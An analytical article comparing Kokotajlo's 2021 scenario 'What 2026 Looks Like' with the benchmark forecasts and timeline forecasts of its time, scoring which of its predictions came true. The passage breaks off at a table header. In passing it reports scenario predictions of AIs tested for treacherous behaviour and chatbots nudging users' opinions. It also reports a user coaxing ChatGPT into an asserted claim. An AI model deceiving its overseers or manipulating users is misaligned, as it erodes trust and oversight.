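# Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" compared with other AI forecasts of its time

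## What did "What 2026 Looks Like" predict, and what is it being compared with?

*What 2026 looks like* is an imagined history of artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced technology could lead to very bad outcomes. Kokotajlo calls it a vignette, meaning one detailed path through the coming years, with dates and a few numbers but no probabilities. Its final year is now almost over, so most of it can be checked against events and compared with three other AI forecasts that were current in 2021.

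When Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, the best-known AI system was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and people mostly used it by typing the start of a text for it to continue. ChatGPT came out more than a year later. At the end of August, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that language models were just starting to sound like people who talk without thinking very hard.

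### How Kokotajlo wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote the vignette for an online workshop he ran on 25 and 26 June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. According to his announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), participants would write plausible future histories, read one another's, object to the implausible parts (for example, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?") and revise. One aim, according to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), was to find out whether abstract views about AI, including those that end in extinction, have any plausible concrete version. Nobody tried to select scenarios that would give an unbiased picture as a set.

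Kokotajlo's own procedure was simple. He wrote a history of 2022. He then treated that history as though it had happened and asked what 2023 would look like in such a world, and he repeated the step up to 2026. In the language of probability, each year is conditional on the years before it:

P(whole story) = P(2022) × P(2023, given 2022) × P(2024, given 2022 and 2023) × …

An early mistake therefore carries into later entries. If the 2022 entry is wrong, the 2025 entry describes what follows from a 2022 that didn't happen. The time between entries may also affect the pace of the forecast. A writer seems to need some news for each entry, so somebody who writes one every two years might well tell much the same story at half the speed.

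Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing the vignette. Writing out a concrete case can show its author that something is more or less plausible than it had seemed. Serious discussion of AI's future was mostly abstract, focusing on growth rates and threshold dates, and he thought stories were a neglected complement. In his view, most fiction doesn't help, because the writer picks an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas in reality each event follows from earlier ones. He also wanted to improve on the stories of AI catastrophe by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which people found useful but which had no dates, durations or numbers. He quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write a trajectory with world GDP for every year. The vignette has dates and some figures, but no GDP series.

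Kokotajlo wrote that at many points in *What 2026 looks like* he settled for something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and that he expected the actual world to "diverge quickly" from the story. He challenged anyone who would count the divergence against his judgment to produce their own vignette from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. By that standard, a story with many errors can still be the best one available.

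Kokotajlo posted a copy elsewhere a day later under the original, longer title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A median forecast is the value that a forecaster thinks reality is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Strictly, a whole story can't have a median the way a date or a sum of money can, so the subtitle, which he later dropped, is best read as "roughly the middle of what I expect". He had intended to continue the story past 2026 to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and beyond, as he recalled in the announcement of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that he wrote with several others after a period at OpenAI.

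### The story, year by year

"What 2026 Looks Like" uses "bureaucracy" to mean many model calls, or many models, arranged to work on one task; people would now call this an agent or a scaffold. Kokotajlo's example is an assistant that you tell to buy a USB stick. One part of the system recognises the command as a shopping task and activates a "smart buyer" skill, which searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews for a few options, and makes the purchase. The smart buyer is itself a small bureaucracy of prompts that pass work to one another, and it is part of a larger one that might also have a skill for building websites.

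Kokotajlo also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use something like 5×10^25 FLOP, or fifty trillion trillion arithmetic operations by a computer. PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, used about a twentieth of that, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

In the scenario's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind have multimodal models about the size of GPT-3, which learn from images and video as well as text. The companies train these models further to answer questions or hold a conversation. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them even though intellectuals consider them shallow. The first bureaucracies appear but are not yet very useful. In a note added the day after posting, Kokotajlo predicted that the chatbot market would grow faster than a published projection of around 30% a year.

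"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that in **2023** the biggest models will have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training one will take a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Hype will be enormous, and venture capital will pour into start-ups. Most of the new apps won't work, but revenue will be high enough to pay back the training costs within a year or so. Almost half of the AI risk community will by then think some point of no return will probably come by 2030. Self-driving cars and delivery drones will still look far off.

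In the **2024** entry, nobody trains a substantially bigger model. Companies refine the models they have, some of the apps that failed in 2023 start to work, and the hype fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect. Some bureaucracies have the model write notes to itself, but it strays off task and drifts into gibberish. Much of the entry is about propaganda. Russia and American political campaigns use language models to shift opinion, platforms use neural networks to censor, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved views.

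**2025.** AI plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, as well as human experts do. Researchers achieve this by putting a large multimodal model inside a bureaucracy and training the whole system with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. The fashion is now to run models for longer before they answer rather than make them bigger. Safety researchers set traps to test whether AIs will behave treacherously, but the results are so inconsistent that anyone can find support for any conclusion.

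For 2026, "What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks, thanks to techniques developed for the game Diplomacy. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, and many treat them as friends. Investors are wildly enthusiastic about AI products and there is another chip shortage, but world GDP growth has still not accelerated. The internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Chatbots in the Western left's territory talk at length about their feelings and the injustice of the system because users reward them for it.

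### The other three forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for scoring AI systems. The two of most interest here are MATH, which has high-school competition problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

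A distribution shows how likely a forecaster thinks each possible result is. People usually report its median and its 90% interval, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. If a hypothetical forecast of a score has a median of 50% and a 90% interval from 30% to 75%, the forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to be above or below 50%. The forecaster would normally also give a one-in-twenty chance each to a score under 30% and a score over 75%.

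Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calculated when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training would take. Her median forecast at the time, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was about 2050.

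Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on 18 September 2020, almost eleven months before the vignette, and warned that the numbers were still in flux. It belongs in the comparison because it was the standard reference in 2021. Karnofsky thought it the best available method for a best guess, though he was not a neutral judge, having helped to run the foundation that employed Cotra. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), describes it as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Kokotajlo also more or less adopted Cotra's projections for the falling cost of training, but with progress about 50% faster in the near term and somewhat less willingness to spend. The two forecasts are therefore not independent, and an error in Cotra's cost trends could appear in both.

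This report also compares "What 2026 Looks Like" with forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site that combines its users' predictions into one forecast. Its questions on AGI asked when a system would first meet a written list of criteria, and each forecast was a probability distribution over dates. The combined forecast is the relevant one here, and it is also the one Open Philanthropy mainly scored when it later studied the site's accuracy on AI questions.

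Cotra's date and the Metaculus date refer to different events, since a system could pass a list of tests without changing the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Literature review of TAI timelines*, which combines several such forecasts, includes a caveat about this.

### Scoring a story and scoring a distribution

A grader can score a probability forecast from a single result. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes 80%, the expected score is 0.16, and claiming to be certain would raise it to 0.20. Rules that give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe are called proper scoring rules, and platforms like Hypermind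 typically use one to pay forecasters. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, a grader can measure how much probability the forecaster placed near the actual result or, more crudely, check whether the result fell inside the 90% interval, which even a perfect forecaster should miss one time in ten.

The vignette gives no probabilities to score, so the fair measure is the share of its claims that come true, not whether the whole story does. If it made ten independent claims, each correctly judged 80% likely, all ten would come true only about 11% of the time. With forty such claims, the chance would be roughly 1 in 7,500. Adding detail gives readers more to argue with, but it also makes the complete story less likely to come true. In the ten-claim case, the author should expect eight claims to come true, and would get between seven and nine about 77% of the time.

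The claims in a real story depend on one another, especially when the author builds each year on the last. If models stop improving in 2023, the predictions about the apps, the Diplomacy player and the working assistants all fail. The share of correct claims can therefore vary much more than the ten-claim calculation suggests, so one story is weak evidence of its author's skill.

The share also depends on what a grader counts as a claim and on how hard the claims were. Predicting in 2021 that self-driving cars would still look far off in 2023 was fairly safe, and naming the year in which AI would match human experts at Diplomacy was much bolder, yet a plain count gives the two equal weight. A grader also has to decide how to score a prediction that gets the event right but the year wrong. Vague claims such as "The hype is insane now" are much more open to dispute than a specific figure such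 as 5×10^25 FLOP.

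## How much of Kokotajlo's story came true?

A little over half of the vignette's claims about 2022 to 2024 came true in full, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (LessWrong, February 2025), the only published scoring that seems to use a fixed scale. The grader listed everything in the entries for those three years that could reasonably count as a prediction, and scored each one 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, or 2 for clearly right.

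| Year | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong | Claims | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The post's totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong don't match its yearly rows. With the 19 hits, they add up to 33, the number of predictions the grader found by hand. A language model then found two more, both about 2022, so the grader probably added those to the 2022 row and forgot to update the totals. The post also gives a mean score of 1.43, which doesn't follow from either set of counts.

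These scores are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and running a quick search when unsure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, saw a draft and prompted several changes, but he didn't check every claim. The success rate is 54% if the nine partly right claims all count as misses and 80% if they all count as hits. When the grader had OpenAI's o3-mini model score the 2022 and 2023 claims, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which explains some of the gap.

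The scale comes from Arb, a research firm that had used it to assess the predictions of well-known futurists. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, averaged 0.82. The grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most three and a half.

### Claims about 2022 to 2024

Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 revenue would pay back the cost of training within a year or so. The grader lists this among the three most impressive hits, and it holds up. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, while training runs cost $100 million or more. Paying back a training run is easier than making a profit, though, since the company also has to pay staff and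 run the model for users.

Kokotajlo's prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 FLOP is harder to judge. The grader first compared it with a model that had used 3.5×10^24, which would have made the prediction more than ten times too high, but switched to xAI's Grok-2, at 3×10^25, after a commenter pointed to it. *AI in 2025* gives 4×10^25 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which is closer. But it also gives about 4×10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, so OpenAI probably did much of the training in 2024. If GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 run, Kokotajlo's figure was about eight times too low.

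GPT-4.5 is also relevant to the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, which the grader calls another of the best. Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute it.

Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 because the industry would have built many new chip factories. This was one of the worst misses. The grader found seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. According to Collier, nearly all the planned factories ran late and the shortage got worse, especially for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

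Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast fabs would be built, but he rejected Collier's suggestion that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He pointed out that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars. That prediction wasn't entirely right either, since driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco by 2023.

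Both critics and admirers count the chip controls as right in substance but two years late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, and the vignette mentions export controls only in its 2024 entry. But that entry has the two countries in a "full-on chip battle now", which was true in 2024 whenever the battle started, so a strict grader could mark the prediction either way.

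In the 2024 entry, AI systems also write notes to themselves as they work, but they get distracted and end up writing gibberish. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and other companies soon built their own. Kokotajlo therefore predicted the right technique but expected it to disappoint in the year it took off. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists the notes to self among Kokotajlo's successes without mentioning that he expected them to fail at first. He was more accurate in his related claim that agents would do some impressive things in 2024 but wouldn't be reliable at most tasks.

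Graders can disagree even about whether AI hype faded. The grader thought the claim that it would fade in 2024, as chatbots ran out of new users, was one of the two that seemed most wrong, while a commenter thought it was completely right. Kokotajlo has sometimes been stricter with himself than the grader was. The 2022 entry got the best marks of the three, but in a later comment on *What 2026 looks like* he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

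### Claims about 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published scores for the last two entries. Nardo went through the vignette's claims on 1 December 2026 but only sorted them into right and wrong. The scores below were made for this comparison on the same scale of 0 to 2, and other people could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower.

| Claim | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | 1 |
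| Running models for longer replaces making them bigger | 2025 | 2 |
| Tests for treacherous behaviour give confusing results | 2025 | 2 |
| AIs have no particularly helpful new ideas about AI safety | 2025 | 1 |
| A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | 2025 | 0 |
| AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | 2026 | 2 |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | 1 |
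| World GDP growth has not accelerated | 2026 | 2 |
| There is a new chip shortage | 2026 | 1 |
| Chatbots talk at length about their feelings | 2026 | 1 |
| The internet splits into four ideological territories | 2026 | 0 |

The mean is 1.18, close to the 1.13 for 2024. It would rise to 1.5 without the claims about the LessWrong post, the chatbots' feelings and the divided internet, so it depends heavily on which claims are included.

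**Diplomacy.** Meta's Cicero reached a high level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. He doesn't give it full credit. As he remembers it, Cicero matched human players only when they didn't know they were playing an AI, and its developers feared that players who knew could talk it into giving up everything. He also predicted that the technology behind the assistants of 2026 would come from Diplomacy, which he now calls totally wrong. Companies trained their agents on maths, coding and web research problems instead, and the assistants still arrived on time.

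The prediction about running models for longer is probably the best one in the 2025 entry. According to *AI in 2025*, the year's biggest models lost to apparently smaller ones that had better training after the initial text-prediction stage. The article attributes this to the cost of running giant models and the limits of the available hardware, rather than to a breakdown in the benefits of size. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimates with very wide uncertainty that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026.

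Meanwhile, agents took on longer tasks. A common measure is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Cotra (2026) reports in *Hurtling through 2026* that a mid-January forecast of this measure already looked clearly too low by early March.

**Deception tests.** Researchers did set many traps for AI systems in 2025, and people did argue about what the results meant. Kokotajlo had used "Islam is true" as an example of a claim researchers could get an AI to make if they tried hard enough. He has since tried this briefly on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Full marks for this prediction may be generous, because a year of such experiments would almost certainly confuse someone.

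**New ideas.** The vignette's claim is about AI safety research in 2025, and there is little evidence to score it against. As a broader claim about what AI could contribute to research, it was soon out of date. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the end of July, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, she had decided that her prediction was wrong, though she found the case more ambiguous when she looked more closely. The vignette also predicted an AI-written LessWrong post that would score over 100 in readers' votes, but neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could remember one.

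**Assistants.** Kokotajlo says he feels "pretty good" about this prediction, with good reason. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an explosion in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents by April. He was wrong about the games that assistants would play with their users. Processing live video is expensive, and he admits he should have roughly estimated whether a company would earn enough to cover the cost. General models can nonetheless play some games. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after several months of play, and its Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

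Kokotajlo puts the real number of chatbot users in the billions, so his forecast of "hundreds of millions" was too low. He offers this as evidence that he underestimated how far AI would spread through society. His GDP claim looks right so far, although full figures for 2026 aren't out yet. It was a safe claim, because world growth rarely changes much from year to year. The chip shortage he predicted is also real. *AI in 2025* describes shortages of advanced chip packaging and memory that limit the use of very large models. But the shortage isn't new, because the recovery he expected in 2024 never happened.

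**Feelings.** Kokotajlo calls this prediction partly right and partly wrong, while Nardo counts it as right. As Kokotajlo expected, companies first had chatbots deny having feelings, and some later moved away from that. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution describing the character Claude should have, while OpenAI treats ChatGPT more as a tool. Kokotajlo thought competition for users would push chatbots towards talking about their inner lives. Collier replied that Anthropic and xAI had chosen their chatbots' personalities out of conviction, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

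### Propaganda and the divided internet

The vignette gives more space to propaganda and censorship than to almost anything else, but its predictions about them were its least accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier, "I think I basically missed this." He said AI propaganda did appear, but not on the scale he had feared. The separate internets it predicted, including a Christian one built by Mormons, never formed.

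In a comment on the 2025 scoring, he had joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's creation of Truth Social might mean things were on track after all. He was more serious in the interview, where he said that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and seemed to moderate discussion accordingly. He assumed that they would continue, that AI would make them better at it, and that the right would leave and build its own services. Instead many companies stopped, and some switched sides. Plenty of people on the left still use Twitter, now called X.

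Kokotajlo hasn't completely given up the prediction. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be negligible or as large as he feared. One reader of the interview argued that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion in less visible ways. But Kokotajlo predicted visible changes, such as separate internets and politicians shaped by them, and those didn't happen.

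Nardo concludes that the technical forecasts held up and the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The 2025 grader had a similar impression. Nardo reasons that a forecaster can extend a trend line for computing power or AI ability but has no equivalent for politics. The pattern is real but has exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw the geopolitical battle over chips, and he was wrong about two technical matters, written-out reasoning in 2024 and how companies would train agents.

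### Does the record deserve its praise?

The best-known praise comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write and publicise *AI 2027*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, namely the date of the chip controls, the date of the Diplomacy result and the missing wave of propaganda. The scores fit much better with his later remark that a reader who didn't know the date could take the vignette for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

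Some of the credit is for easy claims, which earn as many points as hard ones. The February 2025 grader tried to correct for this by also rating each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 means generally known, 2 means expert consensus, 3 means speculative but in line with trends, and 5 means no trend behind it. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gives Kokotajlo an average of 3.37 and Asimov 2.50.

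Dividing each of those by the same person's average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned the points:

Kokotajlo: 3.37 / 1.43 ≈ 2.4

Asimov: 2.50 / 0.82 ≈ 3.0

Kokotajlo earned most of his points on claims that the grader rated somewhere between expert consensus and a continuation of existing trends. But the grader made those ratings in 2025, when it was easy to forget how strange some of the claims had once sounded.

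Some well-informed people seem to have expected much of this in 2021. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him the story seemed about right. He also wrote that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away found the story plausible, which he took to mean they hadn't thought through where it was heading. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for each technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The forecast still has value, because few of the people who found it plausible had written down anything similar with dates.

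Selection is a bigger worry. People still read this vignette because so much of it came true. If twenty people each make ten claims and have an even chance of being right about each one, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them will get eight or more right and seem skilled at forecasting. Selection can't explain all of the vignette's reputation, because two newsletters had linked to it by 1 September 2021, less than a month after it appeared. But it could explain the vignette's fame in 2025 and 2026.

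The best check would be to score every similar story from 2021, which is close to the challenge Kokotajlo set his critics. Very few people can accept that challenge, because only those who wrote a vignette at the time are eligible. AI Impacts ran two small workshops and published only some of the results.

Another 2021 vignette is by Katja, presumably Katja Grace, who ran the workshop with Kokotajlo. In it, a hand-sized disk called Pepi goes on sale in 2025. It watches and listens to everything around its owner, makes suggestions and handles bookings and bank transfers, and soon everyone has one. No such device caught on in 2025. The story was more accurate about how AI companies would build one. They train Pepi first to say what a person would say and then to say what people are glad to hear, which is roughly how companies went on to make chatbots. Thousands of other AIs watch Pepi for bad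 behaviour. But the story has only one date and no figures for computing power, revenue or the economy, so it had much less chance of being wrong than Kokotajlo's.

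## How far off were the forecasts for MATH and MMLU?

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the best score on MATH to reach 52% by June 2025. It reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but by much less. These forecasts take far less judgment to grade than Kokotajlo's story, so people have mostly argued about why the forecasts were so wrong.

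### The contest

Steinhardt's research group set up the contest in the summer of 2021 with four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests robustness by having a system classify small pictures altered slightly to fool it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the years 2022 to 2025.

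*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH's 12,500 problems, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In one of the easier ones, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to find how many different pairs he could pick (7). In a harder one, the solver has to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions to x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1 (the answer is (1 − √2)/2). A system gets credit only if its final answer is exactly right. Students who tried the problems for the benchmark's creators scored between 40% and 90%, as Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper noted in 2023 on their blog, Planned Obsolescence.

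| 30 June | Median MATH forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The best score when the contest began was 6.9%. The 2024 result comes from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics, which Google described that May. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) lists the same score beside the MATH question. For 2025, only a minimum is known. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked about the best score by 1 January 2025, which resolved at 94.8%, the score OpenAI had published for o1. A record can't fall, so the June 2025 figure must be at least that high. The question about June itself, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), had still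 not been officially resolved in October 2025.

These scores don't all come from the same test. *HARP* (2024), a paper introducing a harder set of competition problems, points out that the o1 models' results are for MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. OpenAI had picked the 500 at random from the 5,000 in the test set for its 2023 work, which produced the 69.6% score. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points for a score near 70% and two for a score near 95%, which is too small to affect the comparison with forecasts of 21% and 52%.

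MATH scores that depend on a calculator or on running code don't count. This excludes the 84.3% that GPT-4 had reached with a code-running tool by August 2023. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's 2023 review, one of MATH's creators explained that in some competitions a short script could try all 1,000 possible answers. The rule wasn't clear to everyone, and Steinhardt himself had listed calculators as one way the record might rise.

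On MMLU, the median forecast made in 2021 for June 2022 was 57.1%, and the actual result was 67.5%. Random guessing would score about 25%, and expert-level performance in every subject would score about 90%. Planned Obsolescence describes the forecast as a rise from 44%, but that was GPT-3's score when the benchmark came out in 2020, and the record had reached 49.8% by the time of the contest. The forecasters expected a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was almost 18.

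### What produced the jump in 2022

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Its training data kept the formulas that programs for collecting web text had often discarded. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before answering. This worked, although Kokotajlo had expected AI systems' notes to themselves to end in gibberish even two years later. The largest model attempted each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer.

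| Parameters | Score with one answer | Score with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

These figures are from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers tend to differ. If a model gets a problem right in 30 attempts out of 100 and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 times, the right answer wins. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40 times, that answer wins, and voting does worse than a single attempt, which would be right 30% of the time.

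Voting added about 17 points to the largest model's score. Making the model almost nine times bigger added only about 6 points without voting and 7 with it. MATH's creators wrote in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were largely right that better methods were needed, but those methods arrived within 15 months.

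Voting doesn't explain the whole error, since even the smallest Minerva model, giving a single answer, beat the 12.7% median forecast. Later scores without voting were also ahead of the forecasts. *Gemini* (2023), a technical report Google published that December, gives 53.2% for Gemini Ultra, already above the median forecast for June 2025.

### Were the forecasters unlucky?

Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the first question resolved, apparently by coincidence. Steinhardt puts the previous record at about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

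That helps the forecasters only on the first MATH question. The 2023 result was more than three times the median forecast made in 2021, and a day's delay wouldn't have mattered. There was no last-minute surprise on MMLU either. DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60% by December 2021, more than the forecasters expected for June 2022, and DeepMind's Chinchilla set the 67.5% record in March 2022.

Low pay may have mattered a little. Steinhardt calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's question. The 2022 questions were probably worth less, because the contest's total prize money rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. If the $3,000 was split evenly among the contest's six questions (two were about computing power), the MATH question was worth about $500, or around $8 a person.

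A better excuse is that Hypermind limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. Lifland, who took part, complained about this at the time. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. But he hadn't used the full width allowed on MATH, and he was 90% sure that the actual result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt judged Lifland's MATH forecast to be even further off than the crowd's. Steinhardt had shown the wrong chart, but Lifland said his forecast looked little better in the right one.

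Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. They saw only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% that year, but a model reached 50.3% four years earlier. Neither poor pay nor Hypermind's interface can explain their low forecast, because they received this fee and used software that let them draw any distribution they liked.

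Machine learning researchers probably wouldn't have done better. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the Hypermind forecasts implied. He thought a system that got more than half the problems right would be impressive, and extending the trend in the forecasts gave 80% by 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do. He had no earlier predictions from other researchers to check, but he had the impression that most expected slower progress than he did.

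Some evidence available in 2021 supported a wider range. One commenter on Steinhardt's first review mentioned LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Few people had tried MATH, so a low score was weaker evidence of its difficulty than it seemed. The commenter thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. Lifland later agreed that he had paid too little attention to how quickly AI systems tend to improve on new language benchmarks.

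The forecasters' big errors were about language models, and their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. In 2022, the video score was 75.3%, against a median forecast of 73.0%, and the score on adversarial CIFAR-10 was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming safe, but a four-point miss on one benchmark is thin evidence for that.

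### The revised forecasts of 2022

After Minerva, forecasters had another chance to predict the scores for June 2023. These were the medians in July 2022:

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. Hypermind did well on MATH, where its distribution was narrow and contained the result, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside its range. The MMLU mistake was worse than it looks because Steinhardt had pointed out in July that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give about 74%, more than Hypermind's median for a year later. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to take that into account.

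The tie for first place is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only two questions and Steinhardt's MATH forecast wasn't independent. He had raised his median from 71% to 73% after seeing the Metaculus figure. He did explain his reasoning, so he could check it as well as the number. He had expected improvements from better use of many answers, more mathematical training and better written-out reasoning. The record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt realised he had forgotten that bigger models usually learn from more data too. The same OpenAI work included a score about ten points higher, but he disqualified it because the system had trained on data that the rules didn't allow.

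Steinhardt also ranked the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, above its superforecasters, who had proven records on other subjects. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was initially only 55%, apparently because many hadn't heard of Minerva. His ranking of the two groups was provisional because the 2024 results weren't in yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across 38 questions on several subjects, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

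Metaculus forecasts for MATH were still too low after the surprise of 2022. The medians that July were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, and the results were 91.1% and at least 94.8%. For 2025, that meant getting at most about one problem in nineteen wrong, compared with the forecast of about one in eight. The MMLU forecasts of 88% and then 93% were much closer. Gemini Ultra had reached 90% by the end of 2023, and by early 2025 the best models were a little above that. This is a good record on benchmarks, but it is only weak evidence about the accuracy of Metaculus' AGI forecasts, which are for much later dates.

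### Had forecasters learned by 2025?

In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted around the beginning of 2025 what that year's best scores would be on five newer benchmarks. The median forecasts were mostly right, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The last column below shows the gain the median forecaster expected divided by the actual gain.

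| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain expected |
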